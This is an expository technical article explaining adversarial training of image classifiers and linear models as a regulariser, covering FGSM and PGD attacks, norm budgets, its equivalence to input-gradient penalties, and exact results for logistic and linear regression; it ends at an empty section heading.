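# Adversarial training as a regulariser: lower test error, learning from unlabelled data, and the attacks it leaves out

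## Adversarial examples, test error and regularisation

Adversarial training means fitting a machine-learning model to inputs that an algorithm has altered to raise the model's error. The alterations are usually tiny, and the algorithm recomputes them during training so that they always target the current model. Researchers know the method best as a defence against people who tamper with a model's inputs. On some tasks it also lowers the error on unaltered inputs, and this use is just as old.

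### Training error and test error

A classifier maps an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes a probability for every class from the input x and its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers, and predicts the most probable class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct class is y. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so it is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training means lowering the average loss over a collection of examples. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

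Training error is the share of the training examples that the finished classifier gets wrong. Users care more about its errors on new inputs. In *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) define the generalisation error as an average over the whole distribution that the data come from, and point out that nobody can calculate it because nobody knows the distribution. Practitioners instead estimate it by holding back some examples, the test set, and counting the classifier's mistakes on them. This test error is a fair estimate as long as later inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. An attacker who chooses the inputs can break that condition.

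A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones, which makes its test error much higher than its training error. It underfits when it does badly even on the training examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports cases of both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

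| Model | Weight decay λ | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Linear classifier | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% |
| Linear classifier | 1 | 21.2% | 20% |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.64% |

The linear classifiers underfit, with high error on both training and test images and almost no gap between the two. The network makes no mistakes on its training images, so the gap equals its whole test error. When Szegedy and his co-authors trained a network of the same shape on only half the images, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose to 2%. The network is still by far the best classifier in the table, but the gap is the part of the error that a better training method might remove without a bigger model.

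### Regularisation

Regularisation is the general name for remedies against overfitting. Goodfellow (2016), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, defines it as any modification of a learning algorithm "intended to reduce its generalization error but not its training error". Many remedies take the form of a regularisation term, a quantity added to the training loss. Weight decay, whose strength λ appears in the table, adds the squared size of the weights w:

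$$L_\lambda(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

The gradient of the extra term is λw, so with a learning rate η (the length of a training step), each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. This is why the method is called weight decay. The classical reasoning is that a model with small weights cannot bend sharply enough to fit each training example separately. If λ is too large, the model underfits, as the linear classifier did with λ = 1.

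For deep networks the classical reasoning is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers for many passes over the data and found that weight decay lowered the test error even though the networks still reached zero training error. They also produced networks with the same final loss and the same weight norm, hence the same value of the formula above, whose test errors differed. They conjecture, with supporting experiments, that weight decay combined with large steps keeps training noisy, and that the noise steers it towards networks that generalise better. So a term written as a penalty can lower test error through some other mechanism. The same caution applies to the penalties that adversarial training introduces.

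Dropout, introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), regularises without adding a term to the loss. It switches off a random half of the network's hidden units on each training example, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. At test time the whole network runs, which gives roughly the average prediction of the many thinned networks used in training. A worked example in *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, shows the effect over 45 passes through a training set. Without dropout, the error on held-out images levelled off while the training error kept falling, but with dropout both fell together.

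Dropout helps only when a model would otherwise overfit. In the experiments of *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), the best dropout rate was zero once the dataset was large enough or the model small enough, and standard dropout could then lower test accuracy. The benefit of any regulariser may likewise depend on how much data and how large a model it was tested with.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

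An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and his co-authors coined the term. They took an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest perturbation (the change added to the image) that would make the network return a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded on every network they studied and for every image they tried, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

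The direction of an adversarial perturbation matters a great deal, because random noise of the same size does almost nothing. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy on the altered digits to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

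The literature uses several measures, called norms, to quantify how small a change is. For example, a three-pixel image might be changed by the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The ℓ∞ norm (also "max norm") is the largest single change: 0.2.

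The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation above is within an ℓ∞ budget but outside an ℓ2 budget. The difference grows with the number of pixels, because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. On a 784-pixel digit, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits perturbations whose ℓ2 norm is as large as 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

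To choose ε, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the precision of the data. An image that stores 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore differences of that order too. For MNIST they went up to 0.25, because its pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that ε also has an upper limit, since an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right.

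A threat model is a set of assumptions about which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may have to prepare the attack on another network and hope it carries over, which it often does. Szegedy et al. trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the perturbations made for one of them to a size of 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

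### Two attacks

Szegedy's search used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, and had to solve a fresh optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
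3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign.

In a formula, the altered input is

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the gradient at three pixels is (2.0, −0.1, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Each pixel changes by the full ε, however little it affects the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the worst perturbation available under an ℓ∞ budget. Networks are only roughly linear near a given input, but the attack often still works. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on the MNIST test set to 99.9%. The attack requires one extra run of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary training.

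Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation and follows the loss where it curves:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Bring back to the limit any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value (the "projection").
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

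On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a 0–255 pixel scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed set and then move along it.

### Training on the attacks

Game-theoretic work on classifiers that face an opponent goes back to 2004 and 2005, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). Szegedy and his co-authors were the first to apply the idea to neural networks. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A small network trained this way, with weight decay, had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for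 a network of that size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout. This was a preliminary result on one easy dataset, and the improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images.

A year later, Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that such training regularised the network "somewhat", but that L-BFGS required too much computation for more extensive experiments. FGSM was fast enough to make such experiments practical. They trained the network to minimise the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of the same images, recomputing the perturbations against the current weights throughout.

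Later work mostly dropped the mix and trained on altered inputs alone. Its objective, which Mądry and his co-authors made the standard statement of the problem, is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, the inner maximisation looks for the perturbation of each example, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The expectation averages these worst losses over the data, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, this step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the inner search has found the true maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply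 here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and his co-authors.

If the largest loss within the budget is small enough at some input, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction there. PGD cannot establish this, because failing to find a harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. According to Bai et al., conventional adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, since every weight update must wait for several steps of attack.

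### Two aims that can conflict

Clean error is the error rate on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be part of the definition because accuracy depends on it. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and his co-authors trained adversarially classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the best possible attack.

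A method can lower clean error without improving robust accuracy. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained an MNIST network with dropout that misclassified only 0.94% of clean digits, yet a network of the same kind misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by FGSM. Adversarial training improved both results. Clean error fell to 0.84%, and a larger network trained in the same way misclassified 17.9% of the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, robustness came with lower clean accuracy. The network with 45.8% robust accuracy classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

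The conflict also appears without adversarial training. In the MNIST table above, raising λ from 0.0001 to 1 more than doubled the perturbation needed to make the linear classifier misclassify every training image, from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

A labelled example is an input paired with its correct class, usually supplied by a person, while an unlabelled example is the input alone. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, unsupervised learning uses unlabelled ones, and semi-supervised learning uses both, typically a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. FGSM and PGD, as described here, change an input to raise the loss, and computing that loss requires the label y, so this form of adversarial training cannot use unlabelled data directly.

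## How training on adversarial examples adds a penalty to the loss

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra term inside the loss. For a neural network, adversarial training only approximately adds a similar term, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

### The exact penalty in logistic regression

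Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant, and predicts the class that matches the sign of the score. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The cross-entropy loss depends on nothing else:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

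Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may add any perturbation δ whose entries lie between −ε and ε. This changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum with one term per input value. The term for input value j can lower the margin by at most ε|wⱼ|, which happens when δⱼ = −yε sign(wⱼ). The attacker can choose every entry this way at once, so the largest possible drop in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁. Since the loss rises whenever the margin falls, the same perturbation is also the worst one for the loss:

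$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\right)\right)$$

FGSM finds exactly this perturbation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to x always points along −yw. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the result in 2014, but in their printed formula y multiplies the whole expression, giving y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b), which is right only for y = 1. For y = −1 the sign of ε‖w‖₁ flips, so the formula gives a worst-case loss below the clean loss, which is impossible. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the general form for a model without b.

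For example, if w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0, then ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, and the input x = (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) with label y = 1 has a margin of 1. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The drop is the same for every input, but its effect on the loss depends on the input's original margin.

| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
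|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 2.441 | 0.314 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.420 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The drop is small with three inputs. With n inputs whose weights have an average size of a, it is εan, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large drop. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with one weight for each of the 784 pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

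### How the penalty differs from weight decay

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squared size. But ℓ1 weight decay with coefficient ε adds ε‖w‖₁ to the loss itself, which in the example above is 0.35 at every margin. Adversarial training instead subtracts the 0.35 from the margin, inside the logarithm. This always raises the loss by less than 0.35, and by almost nothing on examples that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore called ℓ1 weight decay the more "worst case" of the two, since its penalty remains even when the margin is large.

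The increase stays close to its full size on badly classified examples, as the first row of the table shows. A model that underfits has many such examples, so the penalty behaves almost like plain weight decay and shrinks the weights when the model already fits too poorly. Goodfellow and his co-authors also noted that adversarial training worsens underfitting in this case.

Growing the weights reduces the worst-case loss only on examples that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the margin and the amount by which an attacker can reduce it by ten. If the attacker can reduce the margin by 0.35 before scaling, an example with a margin of 1 ends up with a margin of 10 and a possible drop of 3.5, and its worst-case loss falls from 0.420 to 0.0015. An example with a margin of 0.2 is classified correctly without an attack,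 but a drop of 0.35 pushes it over the boundary, and the same scaling raises its worst-case loss from 0.77 to 1.70. To reduce the loss on examples like this one, the model has to change the direction of w, that is, which inputs it relies on.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more. Each class has its own weight vector, and an ℓ1 penalty adds up the sizes of all of them, as if the attacker could perturb the input separately for each class. But the same perturbation affects every class's score, and it usually cannot line up with every weight vector. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the overestimate is larger still in a deep network.

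Their experiment on MNIST fits this argument. They trained maxout networks (networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions) and got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they tried ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer instead, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε, was already too large, and the network got stuck with an error above 5% on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but had no regularising benefit. The factor of a hundred exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The two coefficients are directly comparable in logistic regression, but a first-layer penalty in a network sums the weights of hundreds of hidden units, so a usable coefficient would have to be much smaller in any case. The failure of weight decay to help at any coefficient they tried is stronger evidence for the argument.

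### The general case is a penalty on the input gradient

A neural network has no single weight vector w, but near any particular input its loss is roughly linear, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. To first order,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

The attacker wants the second term to be as large as possible within the budget. The largest value that a perturbation of size one can give it is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖·‖∗. A perturbation of size ε can achieve ε times as much, so

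$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

Adversarial training approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around each training input. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives this penalty for all ℓp norms, with FGSM as the ℓ∞ case. The penalty measures the loss gradient in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

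The logistic example allows a check. At a margin of 1, the gradient of the loss is −0.269 times w, or (−0.538, 0.269, −0.134), where 0.269 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.941, so the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.313 + 0.1 × 0.941 = 0.407 under an ℓ∞ budget. The true value is 0.420. The same calculation works for the other two norms, always with ε = 0.1:

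| Norm of the budget | Worst perturbation | Penalty | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.094 | 0.407 | 0.420 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.062 | 0.375 | 0.380 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.054 | 0.367 | 0.371 |

An ℓ2 attacker moves along the gradient, while an ℓ1 attacker uses its entire budget on the input value with the steepest slope. Lyu and his co-authors preferred the ℓ2 budget. They considered the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets less natural because their penalties treat directions of the input space unequally.

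The penalty also shrinks when a neural network confidently predicts the correct class. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the input is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, multiplied by the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input. That difference shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches one. Lyu and colleagues illustrated this by magnifying the ℓ2 perturbations of ten MNIST digits tenfold. Digits that the network classified confidently, such as 0 and 1, stayed clear, but a 6 classified with less confidence lost one stroke, gained another and ended up looking like a 5. They concluded that the method adjusts the regularisation for each example according to how well the model does on it, which weight decay cannot do.

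When training uses the average of the clean loss and the perturbed loss, as in the FGSM experiments of 2014, the penalty is half as large because the clean half contributes none. The total is then L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖∗. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) stated this version as a formal proposition and then tested it.

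### From a gradient penalty back to adversarial training

A programmer could also add the gradient penalty to the loss directly, without constructing adversarial examples. But the penalty already contains a derivative, the input gradient, so to minimise it the training routine has to differentiate a second time to find how that gradient changes with each weight.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, used a standard numerical shortcut, the finite difference, which estimates a derivative from two nearby values:

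1. Run backpropagation on the clean input, and keep the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input.
2. Turn the input gradient into a direction. For an ℓ1 penalty this is the sign of each entry.
3. Move the input by a small amount φ in that direction. For an ℓ1 penalty the result is an FGSM example.
4. Run backpropagation on the altered input, subtract the clean weight gradient from the new one, and divide by φ.

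The outcome approximates the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. If the penalty has strength λ, the full training step follows the direction

$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\right)\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)$$

where x̂ is the altered input. With λ = φ/2 this is an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples, and with λ = φ it is training on adversarial examples alone. These are the same strengths, ε/2 and ε, that the first-order expansion gives. So an ordinary step of adversarial training is also an approximate step on a gradient-penalised loss, provided φ is small enough for the finite difference to be accurate.

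Both procedures treat the altered input as fixed while they update the weights, although an attacker would respond to the new weights with a different perturbation. A training step might in principle anticipate that response, but it can't with FGSM because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Goodfellow and his co-authors also tried smoother perturbations, such as small rotations of the input, which let the training step take the attacker's response into account. The regularising effect was much weaker, and they suggested that this was perhaps because these perturbations were easier to resist. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether anticipating the attacker's response is useful.

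### Random noise and double backpropagation

Adding random noise to training inputs is an older regulariser, and a second-order expansion shows why it is so much weaker against an attacker. If the noise has an average of zero, the first-order term ∇ₓL·δ averages to zero as well. What remains depends on the curvature of the loss. For independent noise with variance σ² on each input value,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

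where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along each input value. Earlier researchers had already derived such a term. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, pointed out that it has no lower bound, so that minimising it directly can go wrong. He then showed that for the purposes of training it reduces to a penalty that is never negative and involves only first derivatives of the network's outputs. When the loss is the squared error, this penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the classical technique of adding a squared measure of roughness to a fitting problem.

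In the logistic example, randomly adding +0.1 or −0.1 to each of the three inputs raises the expected loss at a margin of 1 by 0.005. The worst choice of signs raises it by 0.107, about twenty times as much. The gap grows with the number of inputs. If 784 pixels all have weights of equal size, the worst perturbation shifts the margin 28 times (the square root of 784) as far as random signs typically do.

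As a control, Goodfellow and his co-authors trained two maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise. One had +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and the other had noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, respectively, close to the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. The researchers described adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among the noisy ones. Random noise seldom produces these hard examples, and in many cases it even lowers the loss.

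The gradient penalty predates adversarial examples by two decades. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced double backpropagation to lower the error on new characters. It adds a term to the training loss that keeps the output from changing much when the input changes a little. This term is usually the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. Without the square, it would correspond to training against ℓ2 perturbations. Squaring makes the penalty relatively heavier on examples with steep gradients. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) returned to the squared form as a defence, training networks with a penalty on the squared dual norm of the gradient instead of using adversarial examples.

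### Testing the equivalence on networks

The first-order argument holds for vanishingly small perturbations, and nothing in it guarantees that it holds at the sizes used in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that earlier work had used the link between the two methods without ever comparing them in an experiment. They trained many convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, each with a different method or strength:

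- a penalty on the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient;
- training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, under an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 budget;
- training against PGD with seven steps;
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, a regulariser from other work on robustness that also acts on gradients.

For every network they measured accuracy on clean test images, the average size of the loss gradient, and vulnerability, which is the share of images whose predicted class an attacker could change. The attacker used PGD and could change each pixel's value by up to 0.5% of its range.

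The results agreed closely with the theory. The curves of gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy against ε for each gradient penalty lay almost on top of those for the matching kind of adversarial training. Networks trained against PGD behaved much like those trained on one-step attacks. Vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, whichever method had produced the network. All the methods achieved the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, except that the cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths.

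The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties made almost no difference, contrary to what Lyu and his co-authors had expected. The two sets of curves nearly coincided once the ℓ2 budgets were scaled by √d, where d is the number of input values, to match the ℓ∞ budgets per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors suggested that the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. This would make the two norms proportional, so lowering one would lower the other. Training against one norm therefore also protected against the other at this small budget, although protection across norms has clear limits in other settings.

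The main reason for caution is that these tests used a small attack budget. It was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale, while Mądry and his co-authors had used 8 on the same dataset. Simon-Gabriel's team therefore showed that the gradient explains most of the vulnerability to small attacks, but they did not establish how far this holds for budgets six times as large.

They also corrected the earlier estimate of how vulnerability grows with image size. If the weights keep a fixed size, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. But programmers usually initialise a network with weights that shrink as 1/√d, to keep its internal signals at a constant strength, and then the effect grows only as √d. They proved this for a wide class of standard networks before training. To test whether it also held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from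 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. Clean accuracy stayed the same at every image size, while the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew as √d. Stronger PGD training weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

### Where the approximation fails

The first-order formula becomes less accurate as the budget grows. In the logistic example, again at a margin of 1, it gives a worst-case loss of 0.596 for ε = 0.3, while the true value is 0.718. For ε = 1 it gives 1.25, less than half the true 2.58. The logistic loss curves upwards, so the tangent line at the clean input always underestimates it.

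Adding the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, corrects most of the error when the budget is small. At ε = 0.1, it raises the prediction from 0.407 to 0.419, against a true value of 0.420. This term is the whole penalty in virtual adversarial training, where the first-order term is zero. Lyu and his co-authors found that, for ℓ2 perturbations, it resembles the penalty from Gaussian noise. The resemblance is approximate because their derivation replaces second derivatives with products of first derivatives. It suggests that ℓ2 adversarial training applies roughly the same penalty as noise training, plus a gradient penalty.

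The formula can be more seriously wrong for a neural network because the gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training input. The loss can be almost flat there and steep a short distance away. The penalty is then near zero and FGSM finds no large increase in the loss, but a search with several steps may still find one. Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors acknowledged that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, and that their analysis might not explain networks with masked gradients, which no longer indicate where the damaging perturbations lie.

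The penalty also acts only on the training examples. In the same experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images as training went on, but rose on the test images. The gap widened with the input dimension, again as √d. This limits how much a penalty on training gradients can improve robustness or reduce error on new data.

### Exact results for linear models

Lyu and his co-authors thought in 2015 that an exact solution of the min-max problem would be hard to obtain even for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. For a model with a single output the inner maximisation is in fact easy. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, built a detailed theory on the following identity, in which r = y − w·x is the prediction error (the residual):

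$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\right)^2 = \left(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The middle term shrinks as the fit improves, as in classification, but the last term still penalises the size of the weights even when the model fits its training data perfectly. A more general version of this result holds for any convex loss and includes the logistic formula.

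The identity resembles two standard regularisers, ridge regression and Lasso. Ridge regression adds weight decay to the squared error, while Lasso adds the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost the same path as those from Lasso as the strength of the regularisation varied. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the two should approximately match when the input values are distributed symmetrically around zero.

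Adversarial training stops resembling ridge regression when the model has more weights than training examples. Many choices of weights then fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression approaches the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm only as its coefficient shrinks to zero, whereas adversarial training reaches the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm at every budget up to a threshold. A single training example with y = 1 and an input of length 1 shows why. If the model predicts a for this input, and its weights point along the input, the worst-case error under an ℓ2 budget of ε is |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is smallest at a = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and at a = 0, where the weights are all zero, for any ε above 1. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. Reducing the budget further below the threshold does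 not change the solution, so the budget does not smoothly adjust the amount of regularisation.

ℓ∞ adversarial training is easier to tune than Lasso in this setting. The coefficient that theory recommends for Lasso depends on how noisy the outputs are, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The corresponding ε depends only on the inputs and the number of examples, because the middle term of the identity already scales with the residuals. When Ribeiro and his co-authors used a rule of this kind to set ε for predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes, the model did about as well as a Lasso whose coefficient they had chosen by a full search. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends results of this kind to kernel methods, which can fit curved functions.

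Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, gave the first-order expansion a precise form. If the gradient of the loss varies smoothly enough, the average worst-case loss equals the average loss, plus ε times the average dual norm of the gradient, plus a remainder that vanishes faster than ε. For logistic regression and related models under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty is

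$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \times \text{average of } |L'|$$

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. In the logistic example this is 0.1 × 3.5 × 0.269 = 0.094, as before. The formula separates the penalty into the part that it shares with Lasso, ‖w‖₁, and the part that fades as the model fits better.

They then asked how the budget ε should depend on the number of examples n, with the number of inputs fixed. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the estimated weight of an irrelevant input has a positive probability of being exactly zero in the limit. If ε shrinks faster, this effect disappears and the estimate behaves like that of ordinary training. If ε shrinks more slowly, the penalty dominates and the estimate approaches the truth more slowly. Budgets in ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity don't produce zeros, however fast ε shrinks. Even at the best rate,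 the method doesn't reliably identify all the relevant inputs, and Xie and Huo proposed a two-step version that does in the limit. It first fits an ordinary model, then uses the result to weight the perturbation of each input.

For ℓ2 perturbations and inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the average worst-case loss in closed form. If R is half the mean squared error, then

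$$R_{\text{adv}} = R + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2R} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

These are the three terms of the earlier identity, halved and averaged over the data. The analysis tracks stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions and describes adversarial training in terms of an effective learning rate and an effective regularisation strength. Both depend on the ratio of the weight norm to the current error, so they change during training.

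Feng and Paudice studied the direction in which the weights of a logistic regression grow when it can classify every example correctly under every permitted perturbation. The loss has no minimum in this case, so the weights keep growing. Ordinary training is known to settle on the direction that gives the least confident clean example the largest margin. Feng and Paudice proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training, with any constant step size, settles on the direction that gives the least confident perturbed example the largest margin. Earlier proofs required step sizes too small to be practical.

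A dataset from their paper shows how different the two directions can be. It has two examples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the attack budget is 0.25. The best direction for the clean data, (0.89, 0.45), uses both inputs, while the best direction under attack is (1, 0). The attacker can reduce the first example's second input to zero, and the adversarially trained model learns to ignore that input, even though it carries correct information about the clean data.

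Convergence to this direction can be very slow. For any budget and any number of training steps, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive level after that many steps. On such data the loss also keeps rising from time to time however long training continues, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step. A training run of ordinary length may therefore stop well short of the model the penalty favours, even when that model is known exactly from theory.

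## Where adversarial training lowers the error on ordinary data

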